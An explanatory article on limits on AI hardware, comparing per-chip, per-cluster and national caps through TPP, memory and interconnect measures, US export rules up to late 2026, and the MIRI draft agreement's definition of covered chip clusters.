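# Limits on AI hardware: per chip, per cluster or per country

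## What is limited, and at which level

Limits on AI hardware are existing or proposed rules that cap the chips that companies and states use to train and run AI, or that require permission to buy or hold them. The United States introduced the best-known set in October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would locate the world's AI chips and keep any sizeable group of them under inspection.

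Regulators are drawn to hardware because it can't be copied the way data and algorithms can. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large AI projects need conspicuous data centres, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. It lists operations per second, memory and how devices are connected as ways to quantify computing power, so anyone drafting a limit has to choose among them.

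The drafter also has to choose what the limit applies to. A per-chip limit applies to every chip, however many a buyer holds. A per-cluster limit applies to a group of chips that are in one place or work together over a network. A national limit caps a country's total hardware. Proposals can combine these. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an international body set chip thresholds for speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed, and decide how many chips each class of buyer may have.

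### The four measures

Speed, memory, interconnect and power matter to different degrees in training a model and in running it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases in running a trained model. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, then generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

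Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per second. During training and prompt processing, the chip handles many tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, so computing speed often determines how long the work takes. Memory matters more when the chip generates text.

Memory capacity decides whether a model fits. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. NVIDIA gives its H100, the chip that has become the usual yardstick, 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. Serving many users takes more, because the chips also store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Fan, Weng and Li (2026), in *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs*, put that store at about 1.2 terabytes for 128 conversations of 2,048 tokens each, beside 350 gigabytes of weights. (They attach these figures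 to a trillion-parameter model, but 350 gigabytes at two bytes each is 175 billion parameters.)

Training also requires memory capacity for the corrections to the weights and the optimiser's running records. With less memory per chip, engineers have to split the model across more chips, and may have to discard intermediate results and recompute them. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) modelled chips with 80 gigabytes of memory or more and found that extra capacity raised throughput up to 4.9-fold for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters.

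Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read its memory. To generate a token, the chip reads the model's weights and performs only about two operations per byte, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes and perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 295 operations per byte. This ratio is called the chip's ridge point. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that memory bandwidth limits the speed of any task that needs fewer operations per byte than the ridge point, so faster arithmetic does not help.

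At two operations per byte, generating text for a single user leaves over 99 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle. A 70-gigabyte model can generate at most 48 tokens a second for that user, because the chip must read the whole model for each token and can do so only 48 times a second. Operators recover much of the idle capacity by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces tokens for all of them. Even so, *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with half its cores and found that generation slowed by only 22 percent. A regulator who halved the permitted arithmetic speed and left memory alone would harm a company training models much more than one generating text with them.

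Interconnect bandwidth is how fast data moves between chips, servers or sites. It matters because large models do not fit on one chip. Fan and colleagues note that the memory needed to train a trillion-parameter model alone requires on the order of 1,024 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), joined by several network cards of 400 gigabits per second. The load on these links depends on how engineers divide the job. If each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data, the groups must combine their updates to the model. If the chips hold different parts of one model, they must pass intermediate results back and forth, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this traffic is more frequent.

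Bandwidth falls at each step away from the chip. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second and exchanges data with neighbouring chips over NVIDIA's NVLink connection at 900. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis point out that NVIDIA adds both directions together to get 900, while network engineers quote one direction. In one direction, NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second and a 400-gigabit network card carries 50. Delay also matters, and Ma and Patterson argue that it matters more than bandwidth in generating text, where chips exchange frequent small messages. A cap written only in gigabytes per second would therefore mostly limit training.

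Power limits how many chips can run at once. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the servers and switches around it need power too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 newer NVIDIA GPUs, or about 1.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100 megawatts could power about 60,000 of them, not counting the building's cooling. But power becomes a less reliable measure of computing as chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while power consumption took about 15 years to double. A fixed number of megawatts therefore supports far more computation with each generation of chips.

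If only one measure is limited, engineers can compensate by using more of an unrestricted resource. Fan and colleagues describe trading computation for bandwidth, bandwidth for memory, and memory for computation. Buyers would look for chips with more memory and faster links if only speed were limited, and for more chips if the limit applied only to each chip.

### Total processing performance

US export rules measure speed by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that writes those rules, defines it by a short formula:

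TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

For the H100 the sum is short, but it contains a trap. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The starred figure assumes sparse matrices, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The Bureau's definition uses dense matrices, and for these the H100 manages half as much, 989 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. (The factor of 2 is already inside the 989, since specification sheets count operations and not multiply-accumulate steps.)

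Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from raising or lowering the score by choosing a different number format, because chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 8 bits, the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations per second, which again gives a score of roughly 15,800. When formats give different scores, the highest counts, so exporters cannot use the H100's 64-bit score of 4,288, which is based on 67 trillion operations per second.

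The aggregate TPP of a data centre, a company or a country is the sum of the TPP of all its chips. These totals are unwieldy, so people divide them by 15,824, the TPP of one H100, to express them in H100-equivalents. For example, the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues would forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s have an aggregate TPP of 253,184 and cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

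An H100-equivalent measures only speed, so two stocks of hardware with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ widely in memory. Groq's LPU, described in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), keeps its data in a few hundred megabytes of memory on the chip itself. It reads this memory at about 80 terabytes per second, some 24 times the H100's rate, but has less than a hundredth of the H100's capacity. The ratio of speed to memory bandwidth also varies among NVIDIA's own chips. From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit speed grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold. Anyone comparing memory in H100-equivalents has to specify whether they mean 80 gigabytes of capacity or 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

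### Which measures add up

Speed, memory capacity and power can be summed across chips. Ten thousand H100s have ten thousand times the TPP of one, 800 terabytes of memory and a peak draw of 7 megawatts, whether they are in one building or spread across fifty cities. Memory bandwidth can be summed too, although each chip reads quickly only from its own memory. These totals are upper bounds that assume all the hardware is busy, but they are meaningful for a country as well as for a building.

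Interconnect is different because bandwidth belongs to a link between particular chips. For example, 8,000 H100s in 1,000 servers of eight, with no network between the servers, have a total NVLink bandwidth of 7.2 million gigabytes per second. Giving every chip a 400-gigabit network card and joining the servers into one cluster adds 0.8 million gigabytes per second, counted in both directions. The servers can then share a large training run, which they could not do before, but the national total rises by only one ninth.

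A drafter who wants to limit interconnect has to specify whether the limit applies to the bandwidth out of each chip, the network between servers, or the line between two sites. Such a limit works for chips or clusters, but it has no obvious place in a national total, except as a condition on how the hardware in the total may be connected.

### Chip, cluster and country

All three units are less definite than they sound. A chip may be a die (a single piece of silicon), a package that holds several dies, or a board that carries several packages. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have two dies in one package. The company at first counted each package as one GPU, so it called a rack with 72 packages an "NVL72". In March 2025 it announced that it would count dies instead for the next generation, Rubin. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reported that a rack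 with the same 72 packages would therefore become an "NVL144".

Such a change in counting could halve the same hardware's score under a per-chip limit. The Bureau's definition of TPP partly prevents this by adding up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, but someone still has to decide where one circuit ends. Cerebras builds a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, and HotHardware notes that the links inside an NVL72 are fast enough for software to treat the whole rack as one GPU.

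A limit per cluster can define a cluster as the chips in one building or the chips on one network. These are often the same, but a data centre can house several customers whose machines never exchange data, and a company can connect halls some distance apart by optical fibre. If the limit applies to a building, the owner can comply by moving half the chips to another building nearby and keeping them connected. If it applies to a network, an inspector must find out which cables exist and how much data they carry, and the drafter must decide how slow a link has to be before two groups of chips count as separate. That threshold depends on how rarely chips can exchange data and still train a model together.

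A country's hardware can be counted by location, ownership or use, and the choice is more a legal question than a technical one. Suppose a country contains 100,000 H100-equivalents. Domestic firms own and use 60,000 of them, and a foreign company owns the other 40,000 and rents them to customers abroad. The domestic firms also use 80,000 in other countries, of which they own 30,000 and rent 50,000. The country then has 100,000 by location, 90,000 by ownership and 140,000 by use. If two governments count by different rules, they will count some data centres twice and miss others.

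This is already a practical problem for export controls. In 2023 the Bureau cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It responded by requiring a licence for chips bound for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips would be installed. It also raised concerns about rented computing and asked for comments, but did not yet make a rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that export controls still do not stop users in a restricted country from renting GPUs offshore. More generally, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that chip controls assume restricted parties can be kept from renting equivalent computing or combining weaker chips, but provide no means of preventing either.

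### Training runs, ceilings and licences

A limit on hardware is easy to confuse with a limit on the computation used in one training run, partly because the abbreviations are nearly the same. Hardware speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS or FLOP/s), while the size of a training run is the total number of operations (FLOP). That total equals the hardware's peak speed multiplied by the running time and by the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

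Scher and colleagues' draft would limit both training runs and hardware. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s at half their peak 16-bit speed perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second. A hidden run on that hardware could reach the lower threshold in about 15 days but would need about four years to reach the upper one.

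The two kinds of limit also restrict different activities. A cap on training runs doesn't limit how many chips a company can use to run finished models. A hardware cap restricts both training and running models, but a company willing to wait can still complete a large training run.

A rule can set a ceiling, which nobody may exceed, or a licence trigger, above which permission is required. In the draft agreement, 10^24 is a ceiling and 10^22 is a trigger. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is closer to a trigger, since the owner of a larger group of chips may keep it by placing it under monitoring. The TPP thresholds in US export law are also triggers, and their effect depends on how officials treat licence applications. Under the 2023 rule, applications to export the same chip faced a presumption of denial for China and a presumption of approval for many other destinations.

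A government can change its licensing policy without changing the TPP at which a chip needs a licence. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let approved customers buy NVIDIA's H200, with a 25 percent fee on the sales, although that chip is as fast as an H100 and far above the threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that before the decision, the fastest NVIDIA chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the fastest one the company could export to restricted countries, and that afterwards it had 3.54 times as much.

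## The case for limits on each chip

A per-chip limit is the easiest of the three to administer, because the regulator can deal with the few companies that make chips instead of the many that use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

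US rules already make foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package and test those chips responsible for much of the checking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explains in a later amendment, these companies must presume that certain advanced chips belong to the most tightly controlled export category. They can overcome the presumption in three ways, one of which applies when the designer is on an approved list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, removed some of these options. Which ones are removed depends on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to a law firm's summary,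 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chips are also easier to test than clusters or countries. Engineers set a chip's speed and memory bandwidth when they design it, so a laboratory can learn about the whole production run by measuring a few samples. The owner of a cluster can add servers or cables a week after an inspection, and a country's total changes with every delivery of chips.

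A regulator who controls what factories make doesn't have to know where each chip ends up, because moving or reselling a chip doesn't make it faster. If no factory produced chips above the limit, there would be none to smuggle.

This last argument applies better to a worldwide production limit than to export controls. US rules restrict only some destinations, so faster chips are on sale elsewhere and smugglers can carry them across a border. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk of diversion there.

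### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is a good example of a joint limit on each chip. It took effect on January 15, 2026, and put into law the decision to let NVIDIA sell its H200 to China. Officials now review such applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip meets two conditions:

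- its TPP is below 21,000, and
- its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The Bureau names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that pass. The H200's TPP of 15,824 is about three quarters of the limit.

A chip has to meet both conditions. One with a TPP of 12,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second would fail, even though it does arithmetic more slowly than the H200. If only TPP were limited, a maker could combine modest arithmetic speed with very fast memory and sell the chip for generating text.

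The definition of total memory bandwidth gives sellers little room to understate it. It includes memory inside the chip's package and separate memory chips outside it. If the chip reads other memory over a link, the seller may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must include it in one of the two figures.

Sellers must report five figures in their applications: TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity inside the package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. They must also explain any change in the specifications since the product's launch. Only TPP and total memory bandwidth have ceilings. Officials can consider the other figures, but a chip with twice the H200's memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth would still qualify for case-by-case review if it stayed below both ceilings.

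Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the seller's figures. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller. It can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. It must confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the seller declared, but it does not have to confirm peak power. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) also gives a fiscal reason for sending chips through the United States, which is that the government can collect its 25 percent tariff on chips that would otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China.

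A per-chip rule creates little paperwork by the standards of export control. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year, which supports the claim that such a rule burdens only a few sellers.

The Bureau also requires sellers to list any intended remote users from China, Russia and five other countries, describe the buyer's physical security, and confirm that no military user will have access. The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial. These conditions require knowledge of users and places, which a per-chip limit is supposed to make unnecessary. Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can enforce them inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who is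 behind a purchase.

Case-by-case review also gives the officials in charge a lot of discretion. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

### Why the rule also counts chips

A limit on each chip does not limit a buyer's total TPP. A buyer who wants an aggregate TPP of 36 million could not get it from 1,000 chips with a TPP of 36,000, because each is above the limit, but could get it from about 2,275 H200s, which are all below it. It is disputed whether the larger number of weaker chips could do the same work, but a per-chip limit applies in the same way to an order for 2,000 chips as to an order for 2 million.

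The January rule therefore has a quantity condition, but its preamble and regulatory text word it differently. The preamble says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of those to US customers. The regulatory text applies the 50 percent to aggregate TPP and counts US sales from the product's commercial launch to the date of the application. If every unit has the same TPP, the two versions set the same limit. For example, if US customers had bought 600,000 H200s, sellers could export 300,000, with an aggregate TPP of about 4.7 billion.

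The Bureau says its conditions should keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. This aim concerns whole countries, so no specification for a single chip could achieve it.

The quantity condition also discourages chips made to fit the limits. Imagine a package that contains two dies and has a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. It fails both tests. If the maker put each die in its own package, with a TPP of 18,000 and 4,000 gigabytes per second, both halves would pass. But if the maker had never sold the halved version in the United States, its export allowance would be 50 percent of zero. (The rule's summary also restricts the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.)

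The condition is much looser for a chip that has sold well. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the condition would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. A million H200s have a total TPP of about 15.8 billion.

The condition also doesn't set a national limit, because it applies to each product separately. A second qualifying product brings a second allowance, and each allowance grows with US sales. The condition doesn't count the chips that China makes itself, those it already owns or those its companies rent abroad. The Bureau didn't address large-scale renting until November 2026, when it introduced a separate rule based on the combined total of chips in a data centre.

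### Performance density

The Bureau had tried to deal with large numbers of small chips before. In 2023 it added a measure called performance density, which relates a chip's speed to its size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable die area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories make. A maker therefore cannot lower the score by adding cheap memory dies, or cheap logic dies with older, flat transistors, to the package.

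The strictest export category covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second category covered less dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For this category, the 2023 rule let exporters notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence.

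Suppose a company wants to supply a TPP of about 16,000 and can choose among four designs, all for data centres:

| Design | TPP per chip | Logic area per chip | Performance density | Treatment under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large chip | 16,000 | 800 mm² | 20 | Strictest category, because of its speed |
| 8 small chips | 2,000 | 100 mm² | 20 | Strictest category, because of their density |
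| 11 smaller chips | 1,455 | 73 mm² | 20 | In neither category |
| 7 large, slow chips | 2,300 | 750 mm² | 3.1 | In neither category |

The Bureau of Industry and Security was worried about cases like the eight small chips. It wrote that a density threshold "prevents the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together match a restricted one. Each of the eight has less than half the TPP of 4,800 that would put it in the strictest category on speed alone. But dividing the silicon does not change its density, so selling it in smaller pieces does not help the company avoid the density threshold.

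The other two designs show how a maker could get around the threshold. In the first, the maker divides the silicon into eleven chips instead of eight, which brings each chip below a TPP of 1,600, where density no longer matters. The buyer has to connect more chips, but the maker needs no extra silicon. In the second, the maker spreads modest speed over a large die. This is legal but expensive, because the seven slow chips use 5,250 square millimetres of advanced silicon instead of 800 to reach the same speed. NVIDIA's H20, which it tailored for China, resembled this second design. Tang and Tran describe the H20 as the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally buy before the H200 decision, with about a sixth of the H200's power.

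The density threshold makes some substitutes illegal and others expensive, but it doesn't limit how many chips anyone can buy. It also doesn't cover memory or interconnect.

Another difficulty is that ordinary consumer chips become dense enough to cross a fixed threshold as factories fit more computing into each square millimetre. The Bureau therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A laboratory can test a chip's density but not how it was marketed, and a determined buyer could still fill a data centre with exempt gaming chips.

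The joint test of January 2026 does not include density, so a small, dense chip can qualify for case-by-case review as easily as a large one. Only the 50 percent condition limits the number of chips.

### Limits enforced inside the chip

Testing before shipment can show what a chip can do, but not how its owner later uses it. Engineers have therefore proposed chips that count their own operations, stop working without a valid licence, or block fast connections to unapproved chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from deployable now to speculative. It rates on-chip counting and licensing as needing research and development, and on-chip connection limits as speculative.

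Counting operations is closest to existing technology, because the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware, so they would be poor evidence against someone who wanted to cheat.

One sturdier design would scatter thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would shut down an essential part of the chip's logic when the allowance ran out, unless a new signed licence arrived. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The taxonomy describes this budget as tight, because the blocks would also need protection against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or deduce its secrets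 from its power consumption.

Another design would put a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check everything that passes in or out. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but its failure would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip.

The licensing part has a commercial precedent. Intel has sold processors with features that customers can unlock later, and one proposal would similarly cut a GPU to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expired. But Intel's product did not have to resist tampering by a government that owned the chips and had its own semiconductor laboratory.

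Connection limits would let a per-chip rule restrict clusters as well. One proposal from a Bureau request for comment would limit traffic between a chip and anything outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second over an H100's NVLink. No chip with such a restriction exists, and according to the taxonomy no one has worked out what bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs without affecting scientific computing. Training methods that need less communication also make the restriction less useful.

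How secure these features must be depends on who attacks them. A company that wants to avoid reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware. A state can open a chip and alter its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The taxonomy therefore follows the model of nuclear inspections and recommends chips that show evidence of tampering over chips that no one can break into. This standard is sensible, but it gives up one of the attractions of per-chip limits, because inspectors must find the chips before they can check them for damage.

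There is also little time to introduce limits on each chip. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and enough of the new chips would take about four more years to come into use. Even if work had begun in 2026, this would take until the early 2030s, and the limits would not cover chips already sold. Countries that import chips may also refuse hardware that a foreign government can switch off. The United States and its partners can insist on such features only while they control most advanced production, and China is investing heavily in its own chip factories.

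## The case for limits on each cluster

Developers train large models on many connected chips, and a per-cluster limit restricts how those chips can be combined. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in just under two months on 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, according to its technical report (2024). Scher and colleagues estimate that the run took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s would need six years to do that many, even with 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Without a network, the 2,048 chips could not have trained the model by ordinary methods, because it is too large for any one of them.

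A cluster limit also works the same way whatever chips the owner buys. A limit of 12 million TPP would cover both the 2,275 H200s that can get past a per-chip limit and the 1,000 faster chips they replace. Regulators therefore don't need a density threshold to stop manufacturers from dividing their silicon into smaller pieces. They can also count chips sold years ago, which a new production standard would not affect.

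Limits on each cluster mostly don't affect small users. Since 2023, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285, has needed a licence for export to China because it is above the per-chip threshold of 4,800. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster, the lowest that anyone in this debate has proposed, a household could own 47 of these cards without exceeding the limit on speed.

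A limit on interconnect also suits the cluster level, because the drafter can ask how fast the connections between machines are and whether they let many machines work as a single system.

A cluster limit's main weakness is that it restricts training models more than running them. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters at 8 bits each. A company could run a thousand copies of that model on a thousand unconnected servers in different towns, and no cluster would have more than eight chips. Scher and colleagues accept this and concentrate their draft on preventing training. They expect that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

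### Six definitions

The oldest US definition of a "supercomputer" dates from October 2022, when the government restricted exports of chips for supercomputers in China. It covers systems that can perform 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rules.

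President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, but it did not restrict purchases. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that would have raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

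Two policy proposals use speed alone. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) sets thresholds at 10^17 and 10^19 operations per second. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets them at 10^18 and 10^20, and the higher figure caps how fast anyone may run an AI system. The other two definitions, from the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues and the US remote-access rule of November 2026, specify in more detail which chips count as one cluster.

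| Definition | Measures | Threshold | In H100s, with number precision | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "supercomputer" | Speed, volume | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 petaflops (32-bit) in 41,600 cubic feet | About 1,490 at 64 bits; 2,990 at 32 bits | In force; triggers an export licence |
| 2023 executive order | Speed, networking, location | 10^20 operations per second, over 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | About 101,000 at 16 bits; 50,500 at 8 bits | Revoked in January 2025; required reports only |
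| *A Narrow Path* | Speed | 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s | About 100 and 10,100 at 16 bits | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Speed | 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s | About 1,010 and 101,000 at 16 bits | Proposal |
| MIRI draft agreement | Speed or memory; location, networking or joint use | Over 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or over 1,280 gigabytes | 16, at 16 bits by definition | Draft treaty; triggers monitoring |
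| US remote-access rule | Speed supplied to certain customers; links between sites | Over 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | About 758; TPP adjusts for precision | In force since November 19, 2026; triggers an export licence |

(The conversions use dense arithmetic.)

The highest threshold in the table is more than 6,000 times the lowest, and much of that gap comes from the drafters' different aims. The executive order was meant to inform the government about a few of the world's largest machines, while the MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from secretly training a moderately sized model.

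Number precision also makes a large difference. The executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without giving a bit length. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, so a cluster would reach 10^20 operations per second with about 44,000 chips at 16 bits or 11,000 at 4 bits. TPP avoids most of this problem because it multiplies operations per second by bit length.

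The supercomputer definition has the opposite problem, because 64-bit arithmetic matters for simulating weather or weapons but hardly at all for AI. NVIDIA cut 64-bit speed sharply in its newer B300 chip, to roughly 1.2 trillion operations per second, so a buyer would need about 80,000 of them to reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. The 32-bit alternative still covers a cluster of about 2,700 B300s, so the definition works for now, but only because NVIDIA has kept 32-bit speed high.

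The volume test separates one dense machine from computers scattered around a site. The 41,600 cubic feet correspond to 6,400 square feet of floor under racks 6.5 feet high. If each rack takes up four feet by four feet, 400 fit. An owner could stay below 1,490 H100s in that space by putting fewer than four in each rack, though one ordinary server holds eight. That would waste a lot of floor, but floor is cheap compared with chips, so an owner could, at least in theory, spread a very large system thinly enough to pass.

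Tests based on a building or a volume also miss clusters that span several sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. There is demand for this service because power, land and permits for single large sites are limited. The executive order would have counted the two buildings separately, and they are too far apart to fit into one supercomputer envelope. The MIRI draft and the remote-access rule would probably count them together.

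### The MIRI definition

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call the unit they would regulate a "covered chip cluster". They would require governments to move every such cluster into a declared facility, or declare the facility it is already in, and open it to monitoring.

The definition begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". AI chips are circuits designed mainly for AI, but the draft also includes other hardware that an owner could repurpose, and it leaves the exact boundary to an annex. Scher and colleagues don't rely much on that boundary. They want any set of chips monitored if it can train or run AI models and its total capacity is above the threshold.

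The set becomes a covered cluster when its "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory" exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. For capacity, inspectors would add up the TPP of the chips and compare the sum with 253,184. The draft also gives this limit as 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is easy to misread, because 15,824 is also the TPP of a single H100. (Sixteen chips at 989 trillion operations and one chip at 989 trillion times 16 bits give the same number.)

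The draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of speed, so it sets a separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues included this limit to hinder covert training across several small clusters. A cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit. The memory limit matters most for chips that have more memory than an H100 for the same speed. Sixteen H200s are within the speed limit, but each has 141 gigabytes, so only nine fit within the memory limit. A standard server with eight of AMD's MI325X chips has 2,048 gigabytes, so it would be a covered cluster by itself, even though its speed is below 11 H100-equivalents.

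Memory also complicates the promise to leave hobbyists alone. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared by its main processor and graphics cores. Three of them have 1,536 gigabytes in total and cost less than $30,000, while 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars. Three Macs in one house might need international monitoring, depending on how the annex defines AI chips and accelerator memory.

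The draft then explains when chips form a networked cluster. Any one of these conditions is enough:

- they are physically in the same place,
- the bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

Servers can meet the co-location condition without being connected to each other. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, for a total of 24. As written, the condition would apply even if the servers belonged to three unrelated companies. This is harsh on data centres that rent space to many small customers, but there is a good reason for it. An owner can connect servers in the same building in an afternoon, so an inspector's separate counts could be out of date the same day.

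For the bandwidth condition, Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It is slow for an AI cluster, at one sixteenth the speed of a single 400-gigabit network card. The figure is a sum, so several slower lines can together exceed it. Two sites joined by one 10-gigabit line would stay below it, but three sites with such a line between each pair would have 30 gigabits in total.

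The joint-work condition has no minimum bandwidth, so it would still cover the two sites with the 10-gigabit line if they trained a model together. That matters for low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange data only occasionally. But it is the hardest condition to check. An inspector can count servers and read a cable's rated speed, but has to know what the chips are computing to decide whether they are working together.

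The draft lists some systems that would clearly qualify, most of them far above the limits. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of the company's Ascend chips, has the speed of about 300 H100s and the memory of about 600. A group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips is closer to the limits. Its 1,024 gigabytes of memory are allowed, but its speed of about 30 H100-equivalents is too high.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register their covered clusters, recording each one's location, chip types, chip quantities and connections, and would update the register every 90 days. They would announce chip transfers at least 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not remove working chips from the count by reporting them as broken. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them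 remotely.

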